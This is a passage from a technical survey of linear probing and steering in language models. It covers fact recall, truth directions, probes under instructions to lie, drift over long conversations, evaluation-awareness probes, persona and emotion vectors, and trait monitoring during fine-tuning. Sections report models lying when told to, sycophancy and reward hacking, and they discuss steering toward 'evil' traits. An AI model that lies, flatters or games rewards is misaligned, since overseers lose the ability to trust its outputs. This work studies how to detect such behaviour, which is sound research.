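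The codes can be short because they don't have to be exactly perpendicular. For the output to identify the right attribute, a code only needs a larger dot product with itself than with any other code. With m entries, the dot product of a code with itself is m. The dot product of two random codes is near 0, and the probability that it exceeds ¾m shrinks exponentially as m grows. The number of pairs of attributes that could clash grows only as N², so a length proportional to log N is enough. The proof uses 6 log₂ N entries per code, which gives a total dimension of

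d = 6R log₂ N + 1

For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations this is 1,153, and doubling the number of subjects adds only 96. The reduction applies to the size of each vector and of the MLP, but not to the total number of parameters, because the table of subject vectors has N rows. The facts are still in the weights, but they are now in the table that supplies the model's first activation, where a linear map can extract them without further processing.

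Small one-layer transformers learned similar solutions when Ravfogel and colleagues trained them on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, they memorised every fact at a dimension of 128, well below the proof's 1,153. Models whose subject vectors stayed fixed at random values needed a dimension of 512. In the models that learned these vectors, a linear map for each relation recovered the attributes of held-out subjects almost perfectly.

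The most informative experiment tests where the trained model stores its facts. The researchers froze the model, drew a new set of random facts and calculated new subject vectors so that the old linear maps would give the new answers. The frozen MLP answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly without retraining, whereas its accuracy would have dropped to chance if it had stored the old facts. Models with fixed random vectors scored near chance on the same test.

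Errors in undersized models also fit this account. With a dimension of 48, the model got 59% of the facts right. In 84% of its errors, it gave another attribute of the same subject, such as a person's birthplace instead of their occupation. If the errors were random, this would happen in 0.4% of them.

Questions that combine facts, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", need much more capacity. Answering k steps at once from the subject vector requires that vector to hold the answers to every chain of k relations, so its dimension grows with Rᵏ, unless the MLP contains a large lookup table. If the model writes out each intermediate answer, it can look up that person's own vector at the next step, and the dimension no longer has to grow with k.

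The evidence from real language models is only correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using facts about people, companies, buildings, films and programming languages. Each probe predicted the output vector of the answer's first token from the subject's activation, and the researchers ranked all tokens by similarity to this prediction. Their measure, the mean reciprocal rank, is the average of scores that are 1 if the right token comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on. At the best layer it averaged 0.69 for people and 0.44 for films. On facts from T-REx, a dataset built from Wikipedia, the right token came first in 53–55% of cases, compared with 14–18% for always giving the most common answer.

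The score for people was already 0.44 at the input, before any layer had enriched the name. Parts of a name can hint at gender, language or country, so the probes probably decode some information from the name itself rather than from recalled facts about the person. The rise from 0.44 to 0.69 is more consistent with enrichment. But the experiment included no interventions on these models, so it is still unclear whether large models select attributes the way the small ones do.

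### Places, dates and relative positions

Some facts, such as locations and dates, are numerical. Gurnee and Tegmark built the best-known early probes for these in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), predicting the coordinates of places and the dates of people, works and events from a model's activations on their names. A model can learn much of this from text alone, because places that are close together tend to be mentioned together.

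A probe could predict latitude and longitude well by detecting only the country, because most of the worldwide variation in coordinates lies between countries. Accurate predictions therefore don't necessarily mean that the activations contain a detailed map. Testing the probe on countries absent from its training data, or on towns within one country, shows how much more detail the activations contain.

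*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) studies positions stated in the prompt, as in "The cup is above the table". The weights store no fact about the cup, so the activation holds information the model has just read. A probe cannot distinguish this from information the model has recalled from its weights.

In a study of 61 objects and six spatial relations, linear probes on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters identified the relation almost perfectly, and did as well as nonlinear probes. The study also tested whether the directions for these relations add, so that *above* plus *left* gives the direction for "diagonally above and to the left". The sum and the actual direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 after projection onto the few dimensions in which the relations varied most, but 0.40 in the full activation space.

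The lower figure, a cosine of 0.40, is the better guide to the model's activations. In three dimensions, even two random vectors have a cosine of 0.5 on average, ignoring the sign. A cosine of 0.40 is far above what unrelated vectors would give in thousands of dimensions, but the sum still accounts for only 16% of the squared length of the combined vector. The projection shows that a small part of the activation is arranged like physical space.

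Tehenan and colleagues also added the directions to the last token's activation and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 74% of cases overall: 100% for *above*, *below* and *left*, 79% for *right*, 62% for *in front* and 5% for *behind*. They suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several tokens, but this cannot explain the much worse result for *behind*, which is a single word. Where steering succeeds, a vector added just before the model answers may simply raise the probability of a word such as *above*, without changing the model's representation of the object's position. A question such as "Which object would fall further?" would test this, because its answer depends on the position but does not name it.

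## Whether a statement is true

Linear probes can separate true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", from false ones, such as "The city of Paris is in Japan", often with hardly any errors. Researchers call the weight vector of such a probe a truth direction, but they disagree about whether the probe detects truth, even though its training data is labelled by truth.

### Four properties that usually coincide

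A truth probe could detect whether a statement is true, whether the model represents it as true, whether similar statements are common in text, or whether the model is about to output "true". These properties coincide for most simple statements, so a probe trained on such statements could rely on any of them. They differ in the idealised cases below.

| Statement and situation | True? | Model takes it to be true? | Probable text? | Model's answer |
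|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | yes | yes | yes | true |
| "Paris is not in France" | no | no | yes | false |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra", for a model that has learned "Sydney" | yes | no | no | false |
| "Paris is in France", with an instruction to answer incorrectly | yes | yes | yes | false |

Negated statements help distinguish truth from text probability, because a false one can be more probable than a true one. Marks and Tegmark report that after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta, gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. In their statements about cities, truth correlated with the probability the model gave to the text at 0.85 for plain statements and −0.63 for versions with "not".

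A probe has access only to a model's activations, so if the model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a good probe will probably label the statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia" false. Few experiments can separate truth from what the model has learned as true, because researchers usually choose statements about facts that the model has almost certainly learned correctly. Marks and Tegmark did so deliberately, and they acknowledge that they cannot use their statements to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) cites a 2023 study that found that truth probes sometimes disagreed with the model's output. When the output was uncertain, the probes were often better calibrated, meaning that their probabilities matched the actual frequencies more closely.

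An instruction to answer incorrectly separates the model's answer from the other three properties, as long as the model obeys it.

### Separation, transfer and edited verdicts

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark published the experiments on truth directions that became standard, using LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their statements followed fixed templates and covered the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). They added versions with "not", "and" and "or", and used more varied statements from earlier work as harder tests.

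A patching experiment with two prompts determined where to take activations. One prompt included the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and the other had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Copying activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run shifted the answer towards "TRUE" at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement and the end of the prompt. The activations at the name probably encode which city it is, and those at the end of the prompt encode the model's answer, so the end of the statement was the best place to look for a representation of truth.

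Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most and uses no labels, separated true from false statements within each template. The separating directions sometimes differed between templates. For "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, true separated from false in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

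Probes transferred between very different topics. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy under every fitting method, which shared vocabulary cannot explain. To test whether the probes detected probable text, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on 10,000 non-factual passages that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish translations, where truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95. But they did worse than chance on some sets where true statements are improbable, so the truth probes must detect something besides probability.

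*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests one reason why a model trained only to predict text would represent truth separately from probability. On this account, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that recognises a falsehood can better predict what comes next. The one-layer transformer in the paper first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false along a line.

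Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the directions affect the model's verdict. They gave the model two labelled examples and a new statement about a Spanish word, followed by "This statement is:". At the end of the new statement they added the truth direction if it was false and subtracted it if it was true. For false statements, the measure of success was

effect = (D_edited − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

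where D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". If D were −0.6 for false statements, 0.6 for true ones and 0.42 for false ones after the edit, the effect would be 1.02/1.2 = 0.85. An effect of 1 means the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does genuinely true ones.

| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
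|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Probable and improbable text, difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities changed the model's verdicts about Spanish words. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference in means did this far better than logistic regression, even though both classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The training activations came from statements with no question attached, so these directions are unlikely to encode only the answer the model is about to give.

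The last row of the table weakens the case that the edits act on truth. Editing along a direction that separates probable from improbable text also had a large effect, although that direction classifies truth poorly. Truth and probability almost coincide in the Spanish statements, so this test cannot show which of the two an edit changes. Repeating the test on the negated translations, where true statements are usually improbable, would help to separate them.

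### Finding a direction without labels

Supervised truth probes need statements whose truth people already know. Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt proposed a way round this in 2022, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It uses pairs of opposite statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", of which exactly one is true. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's probabilities for the two members of a pair, training minimises

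loss = average over pairs of [(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²]

The first term of the loss pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two values of 0.5 give 0.25, and two values of 0.9 give 1.45. Before training, the method centres the affirmative and negated statements separately, because otherwise a probe could reach zero loss just by detecting the word "not".

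Truth minimises this loss, but so do many other properties. With n pairs there are 2ⁿ ways to call one member of each pair true and the other false, and the loss is zero for all of them. Suppose a probe gives 1 to affirmative statements about northern cities and negated statements about southern ones, and 0 to the rest. Its two probabilities for each pair add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so its loss is zero even though it does not track truth. Farquhar and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 and argued that CCS finds whichever suitable property is most prominent in the activations.

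The probe in this example has to detect the XOR of negation and hemisphere. Linear probes can decode some XORs, so restricting probes to linear ones does not rule out such solutions. On simple statements, where little else varies, CCS finds directions related to truth. In the 13-billion-parameter model Marks and Tegmark studied, the direction CCS found from statements about cities and their negations had effects of 0.31 and 0.73, roughly the same as those of logistic regression on the same data. The objection matters more for complicated text, where people would also most like to do without labels.

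### Why probes fail on negated statements

In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann tested a classifier that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on affirmative statements, and found that it failed on the same statements with "not" added. They concluded that it had learned something that merely correlates with truth in affirmative sentences.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, replied that the activations do contain a general truth direction, but that training on affirmative statements mixes it with another one. They model the activation of a statement as

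activation ≈ μ + τg + τpq

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is the general truth direction. Along q, true affirmative statements score higher than false affirmative ones, but true negated statements score lower than false negated ones.

To see how this misleads a probe, let μ = 0, g = (1, 0) and q = (0, k), where k sets the strength of q. The true affirmative statements average (1, k) and the false ones average (−1, −k), so the difference between the averages points along (1, k). The last three columns of the table give the scores along that direction.

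| Statement | Activation | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, k) | 1.25 | 2 | 5 |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, −k) | −1.25 | −2 | −5 |
| Negated, true | (1, −k) | 0.75 | 0 | −3 |
| Negated, false | (−1, k) | −0.75 | 0 | 3 |

The probe is always right about affirmative statements. For negated ones, it is always right if k is below 1, uninformative if k is exactly 1, and always wrong if k is above 1. Training on equal numbers of both kinds solves the problem. The second coordinate cancels, so true statements average (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), and the probe learns g.

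Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions in LLaMA3-8B from five topics and tested them on a sixth. The general direction classified affirmative and negated statements well, while q misclassified almost all negated ones. The same two directions also accounted for statements with "and" and "or". Before classifying, the researchers centred each topic on its own average, including the test topic. The results therefore show that the direction transfers, but a working detector would also need a threshold for topics whose average is unknown.

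The strength of q varies by layer. Poulis and colleagues measured q and g at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, q explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and g about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used, each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers g became dominant. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning that it ranked the false statement above the true one in almost every pair, but it worked well in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a transitional stage in the computation.

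The toy example also explains Marks and Tegmark's earlier observation that, in early layers, statements about cities and their negations separate in opposite directions, then at right angles and finally in the same direction. A probe trained on affirmative statements learns (1, k) and one trained on negated statements learns (1, −k). The dot product of these directions is 1 − k², which changes from negative through zero to positive as k falls from above 1 to below 1.

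The direction q could represent the association between a city and a country, such as Paris and France, as Marks and Tegmark had suggested for a feature of this kind. In statements about cities, τp is 1 exactly when the city belongs to the country, whether or not the sentence contains "not". Association fits the early probes better than Poulis and colleagues' description of them as capturing whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. A probe that detected only "not" would give all negated statements similar scores, so its AUROC on them would be near 0.5 rather than 0. To get from association to truth, the model has to reverse the association value whenever the sentence contains "not". This is an XOR, and it plausibly takes several more layers.

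### Counting, arithmetic and other kinds of truth

Most truth probes use facts that a model can recall. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that require several steps, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", and equations with up to three operations. They used Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Probes for recalled facts worked from early or middle layers, but probes for counting and arithmetic worked only from later ones.

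A probe trained on single facts transferred well to negations and conjunctions, but poorly to counting over five cities. A probe trained on counting over two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city task, while one trained directly on that task reached 0.82. The two-city probe may transfer poorly because the model can check two cities separately instead of counting. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic with two operations scored below 0.65 on arithmetic with three.

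Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models classified these statements correctly. If a model often miscounts, a probe that detects what the model represents as true will not match the labels. A low AUROC could therefore result from the model's errors rather than the lack of a shared direction. Longer lists also make the statements longer, so the probe must generalise across length too.

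In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for statements that were true or false by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") or by common ethical standards. Probes trained on any one of these kinds transferred well to the other four. They did badly on cases where the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The AUROC was 0.74 in the version of the model without chat training, so chat training seems to have made the model represent this kind of falsehood less like the others.

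A single probe trained on all the kinds of data did about as well on each as a specialised probe. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence for a general truth direction that probes trained on one kind of data fail to find. They argue that it coexists with narrower directions, which they isolated by repeatedly removing the shared ones. However, a joint probe can succeed without any shared direction. If one kind of truth shifts activations by (1, 0) and another by (0, 1), the direction (1, 1) classifies both, even though the two shifts are orthogonal. Ying and colleagues accept that their general direction may be a combination of specific ones. Testing the joint probe on a kind of falsehood absent from its training data would be a better test of generality, and they warn that the probe may miss new kinds of deception.

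They also report that a covariance-weighted cosine between two probes predicts almost perfectly how well one works on the other's data, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. For probes w_A and w_B and test activations with covariance Σ, it is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Since w_B classifies those data almost perfectly, a probe whose scores closely follow those of w_B must do well too. The result explains why the ordinary cosine can mislead, but the correlation doesn't help predict performance on unlabelled data, because computing it requires a probe already trained with labels for those data.

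Adding the directions to a smaller Llama model had only slight effects on its factual answers. On average, the specific directions raised the log-odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by 0.05 (about 5% in odds), and the general direction lowered them by 0.07 (about 7%). Marks and Tegmark's edits had much larger effects, but they changed whether the model labelled a statement in the prompt true or false, whereas Ying and colleagues tested which answer the model recalls. A direction could control the label and have little influence on recall.

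### Instructions to answer falsely

Instructing a model to lie should show whether a probe detects the truth of a statement or the model's answer. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under honest, neutral and dishonest instructions. On simple affirmative statements, the dishonest instruction cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 10%, while Mistral-7B still answered 92% correctly.

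Probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B predicted the answer that each instruction called for. Long and colleagues infer that the factual information survives and that the model switches the answer in a late step. This may be right, but the probes cannot show it, because the researchers fitted a new one for each instruction. The labels under the dishonest instruction are the truth labels reversed, so a perfect truth probe with its sign reversed is a perfect probe for the dishonest answer. The newly fitted probes would therefore be equally accurate whether the model's representation of truth stayed the same or reversed under the dishonest instruction. Fitting a probe under the honest instruction and applying it unchanged under the dishonest one would help distinguish these possibilities.

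Long and colleagues also compared average activations in terms of the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions. The averages hardly differed between honest and neutral instructions but shifted a lot under the dishonest one, mostly in layers 10 to 16 of the Llama model. This shows that the model represents the instruction. It does not show that the representation of each statement's truth has flipped, because the comparison averages over true and false statements. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) also found in *Decodability is Not Causality* that the features that best match a truth probe do not necessarily drive the model's answer.

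One experiment by Ying and colleagues comes close to testing whether probes detect literal truth or compliance with instructions. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, then showed it true and false statements. They labelled the false statements as honest in this setting because the user had asked for them. Against these labels, a probe trained on ordinary statements would have an AUROC near 0 if it detected literal truth and near 1 if it detected compliance. It scored about 0.55. A probe trained on the dishonest setting scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, but would have scored 0 if it had detected only literal truth with the sign reversed. Neither literal truth nor compliance alone explains these results, so the probes probably detect a mixture of both.

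### The same question later in a conversation

A model's answers can also change without any instruction to lie. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked a factuality direction through several conversations with Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, gave the model each question with both answers, and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one, then summed these differences to get a margin. A negative margin means that the wrong answers scored higher overall.

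In the simplest test, the user announced that it was "opposite day", and two deliberately wrong answers followed. The margin on basic science questions became negative, and the model's accuracy on them fell from 99% to 12%. The probe had evidently learned something close to "the right thing to say here". Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained it on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to separate factual from non-factual answers in both.

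The new probe passed that test but failed in longer conversations. In one, the model's turns contained claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually a claim to be a god. By the end, the margin had become negative for questions about chakras but stayed positive for general science questions. The model's own accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions and from 99% to 95% on the general ones. The margin also reversed for questions about the model's consciousness during a conversation on that subject, although people disagree about the right answers to some of those questions.

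The chakra claims had moved from one side of the direction to the other. The direction had not simply lost its meaning, since the probe still separated general facts in the same conversation. We would expect this if the direction represents either what the model takes to be true or what its current role would assert. Lampinen and colleagues favour the second explanation. Replaying the conversations was enough to cause the change, even though Gemma had not written most of them. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Similar content had much weaker effects when the user had openly asked for it as a fictional story.

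CCS did even worse. In long conversations, its directions usually scored below chance on questions related to the topic and were sometimes unreliable even on general facts. Steering could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

Larger models may not solve this problem. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma changed little, and the 12-billion-parameter version changed somewhat less than the largest one. Marks and Tegmark found that truth directions transfer better between topics in larger models. Increasing model size may therefore make a truth direction more general across topics but less stable over a conversation. Both comparisons involve only a few open models from a single family each, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

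### Format and wording

Drawing true and false statements from the same templates protects truth probes from one serious confound, which arises when the classes come from different sources. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) give an example from research on reasoning, using deductive, inductive and abductive problems from three separate benchmarks. At one layer of Qwen3-14B, a probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but it could have been recognising the benchmark. Accuracy fell to chance after the researchers removed the part of the activations that a linear regression could predict from the source, the number of answer options and the length of the response.

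Sahoo and colleagues conclude from the fall to chance that the probe detected only format, but its accuracy would have fallen even if it had detected reasoning. Each benchmark supplies only one type of reasoning, so regressing out the source makes the average activations of the three types practically the same and leaves logistic regression almost nothing to work with. Their steering experiment is independent evidence, though not strong, since 5 of 20 random directions did at least as well as the one between reasoning types. The study does establish that perfect accuracy on such data doesn't show that a probe detects reasoning. Nor would perfect accuracy show that a probe detects truth if its true examples were encyclopaedia articles and its false ones came from conspiracy forums.

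Similar doubts apply to probes that test whether a model represents that it is being evaluated. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) warns that such probes may respond to the layout of benchmark questions. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, kept the task text identical and varied only the wording that presented it as a test or as ordinary use. Difference-in-means directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while those from different wordings averaged 0.37. Among four Qwen models, the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.82 to 0.94 depending on the description of ordinary use, so a researcher who tried only one wording could have reported that the score rises with size or that it falls.

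Truth directions also depend on wording. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". For recalled facts, the truth directions from the two prompts were almost perpendicular, whereas directions from differently worded questions were closely aligned. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference, so the last token does not explain why the directions differed. The question probably matters because it makes the model prepare an answer, and a probe may detect the upcoming "yes" or "no". The question also improved some transfers between tasks. A probe trained on equations with two operations transferred only weakly to recalled facts when the statements stood alone, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when every prompt included a request for a judgement. All the tasks then end in the same kind of answer,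 so the probe could be transferring by detecting that answer rather than truth.

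## Traits and behaviours of the model itself

A truth probe may detect the "yes" or "no" the model is about to write rather than whether a statement is true. It is more often unclear what probes for traits and behaviours detect, because words such as "angry", "sycophantic" and "deceptive" can describe a text, a character or an action.

### Text, disposition or act

A high score from an anger probe could mean that the user's message is angry, that the model tends to respond angrily, or that its next reply will be angry. These often coincide in ordinary text because angry exchanges tend to stay angry, so a probe for one can be mistaken for a probe for another. They differ when, for example, a chatbot is about to answer a furious complaint politely.

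Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, distinguished the user's emotion from the reply's in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had a direction for each of 171 emotions, and they wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the emotion expected in the reply. In one, the user had just put an entire retirement account into a cryptocurrency on a colleague's advice. Scores along these directions at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, had a correlation of 0.87 with scores over the reply itself, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. Whose emotion a score reflects therefore depends partly on the token at which it is measured.

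Even when measured on the user's own words, the score may reflect how alarming the situation is rather than how the user feels. When a user reported feeling great after taking 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol, a dangerous dose, the "terrified" score in later layers was higher than for 1,000 mg, although the user expressed no fear.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for emotion directions specific to the assistant. In dialogues where each speaker had a different emotion, the direction for the current speaker's emotion was almost the same in the human's turns and the assistant's, and nearly perpendicular to the direction for the other speaker's emotion. Renaming the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. The model evidently represents the emotion of whoever is speaking, so a high score on an emotion direction during the assistant's turn is not evidence that the assistant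 has a lasting mood.

To find such a mood, the researchers trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid an emotion or discussed an unrelated, neutral topic. The classifier chose among 15 emotions, so chance accuracy was 6.7%. On held-out dialogues, it was right 76% of the time for hidden emotions and 39% when the character discussed a neutral topic. But the passages it scored highest in a large collection of natural documents had little discernible emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues.

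Reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task, needs similar distinctions. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) separately tracks whether the model takes a solution to be correct, whether it expects a high score, and whether it is reasoning about exploits. The model reads a fixed set of programming solutions that includes hacks, correct solutions and ordinary failures. Without the failures, a probe could distinguish hacks from correct solutions just by detecting that a solution is wrong.

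### How to extract a persona vector

In 2025, Chen and colleagues automated the search for persona vectors, their name for directions that correspond to character traits. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the five-step procedure and adapt it to models without chat training.

1. The researcher describes the trait in words. "Evil", for instance, means actively seeking to harm or manipulate people.
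2. A language model turns the description into pairs of opposing instructions, one to show the trait and one to suppress it. It also writes questions that give the trait room to appear, such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet.
3. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues combine 20 questions with five wordings of the instruction.
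4. A separate model scores each response from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence. In *Persona Matters* (2026), responses need at least 50 on both scores to stay in the sample.
5. At a chosen layer, the researcher averages the activations over the tokens of each response. The persona vector, v, is the difference in means between the responses that show the trait and those that suppress it.

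The filter in step 4 keeps the signal strong by removing responses in which the model ignored its instruction. If the model ignored the "evil" instruction 40% of the time and answered decently, keeping those responses would shrink the difference to about 60% of its full length, with no matching drop in noise. But the removed responses are also the ones that could best show whether the vector encodes the instruction or the behaviour, because the two almost always occur together in the responses that remain.

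For steering, Moskvoretskii and colleagues add the vector at a controlled size:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Here μ is the average length of the activations at that layer, so c = 0.1 adds a vector one tenth as long as a typical activation. Scaling by μ makes strengths comparable between versions of a model whose activations differ in length.

The researchers applied the method to snapshots of OLMo-3-7B from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict general text. Models at this stage don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex, who "operates with intent to cause harm", and asked what Alex would do. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, but they could already steer the finished chat model.

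So a vector extracted from passages about Alex can change how the assistant behaves. This fits the finding that emotion directions are shared between speakers, and it limits what we can infer about a model's character from a persona vector. A model that never gives harmful advice can still have a vector for "evil", because it has to predict text about evil people.

### How well the scores track behaviour

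*Neural Transparency* (2025) reports that scores along persona vectors rise linearly with the strength of the trait described in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The test used five levels of each trait and five prompts per level. This shows that the vectors capture degrees of a trait, but the wording of the prompts set the levels, so a vector that encoded only the instruction could produce the same result.

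Some trait directions classify the model's responses better than others. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), the "impolite" direction separated contemptuous responses from others with an AUROC of 0.98. The "sycophantic" direction reached only 0.57 when separating responses centred on disagreement with the user from responses with no disagreement. Part of the gap may be because contempt shows in the choice of words, whereas agreement is sycophantic only if the user is wrong.

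Researchers also use trait directions to track changes during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on answers written in character, for example by an evil or sycophantic adviser. The models then showed the trait on other topics too. The researchers link this broad change, and similar misbehaviour set off by a trigger or a prompt, to overlapping representations of character inside the models. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that fixes seven trait directions before fine-tuning and measures the model's scores on them at every checkpoint, using the last token before the reply.

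Fine-tuning also shifts activations for reasons unrelated to the trait. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 versions of Qwen3-8B, each fine-tuned for a different trait, on 50 neutral prompts. About 52% of the length of each version's shift lay along one axis common to all of them. If two shifts had nothing else in common, their cosine similarity would therefore be 0.52 × 0.52, or about 0.27. A trait score can rise just because the trait's direction overlaps with this shared shift, so a model fine-tuned on harmless data is needed for comparison. Traits that were opposites in behaviour did not produce opposite shifts. Of six groups of traits that occurred together in behaviour, only empathy also appeared as an axis in the activations more clearly than chance would predict.

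A shift after fine-tuning may come from the new text the model writes or from a change in how it processes any text. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* separates the two. Let h(M, t) be the average activation when model M reads response t, and let M′ and t′ be the fine-tuned model and its response. Then

h(M′, t′) − h(M, t) = [h(M, t′) − h(M, t)] + [h(M′, t′) − h(M, t′)]

The first bracket measures the effect of changing the text with the model held fixed, and the second measures the effect of changing the model with the text held fixed. The method was applied to the "assistant axis", a direction from *The Assistant Axis* (2026) that relates a model's default assistant character to other roles. For one fine-tuned model, the shift was about −0.06 standard deviations when the original model processed the responses and −0.63 when the fine-tuned model processed them. Almost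 all of the larger shift came from the changed weights, so someone reading the responses would not have seen it. It may reflect a change of character, but the shared drift could also produce it.

### What steering does

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered two open models along persona vectors for 53 traits, including traits of therapists, teachers and software agents. A judge model scored the responses from 0 to 100. The researchers called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points, and steerable if it started below 70 and steering added at least 10.

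In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was resistant to the method. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 were natural and five were resistant, and one could not be tested because the model would not write examples of it. Steering increased hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy the most. All nine traits of software agents, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models.

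The natural category provides little evidence about whether a direction controls the trait, because a trait that starts at 95 can gain at most 5 points. The tested strengths were all positive, and subtracting the vector would show whether these traits depend on it too.

Researchers have also tied refusal to a single direction.

The emotion directions offer the most detailed evidence on behaviour. For Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories per emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences that emotion. They then fed the stories back through the model, recorded its activations, and subtracted the average over all emotions from the average for each one. They also projected out the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral texts, enough to account for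 half the variance there. The method uses characters' emotions and no instructions about how the assistant should behave, so any effect on the assistant has to carry over from the stories.

In the first test of preferences, the model chose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. An activity's rating correlated with its description's "blissful" score (r = 0.71) and "hostile" score (r = −0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read a description raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the standard Elo scale, these changes would move a 50% chance of choosing the activity to 77% and 15% respectively. Across 35 emotions, a vector's correlation with the ratings predicted its steering effect (r = 0.85).

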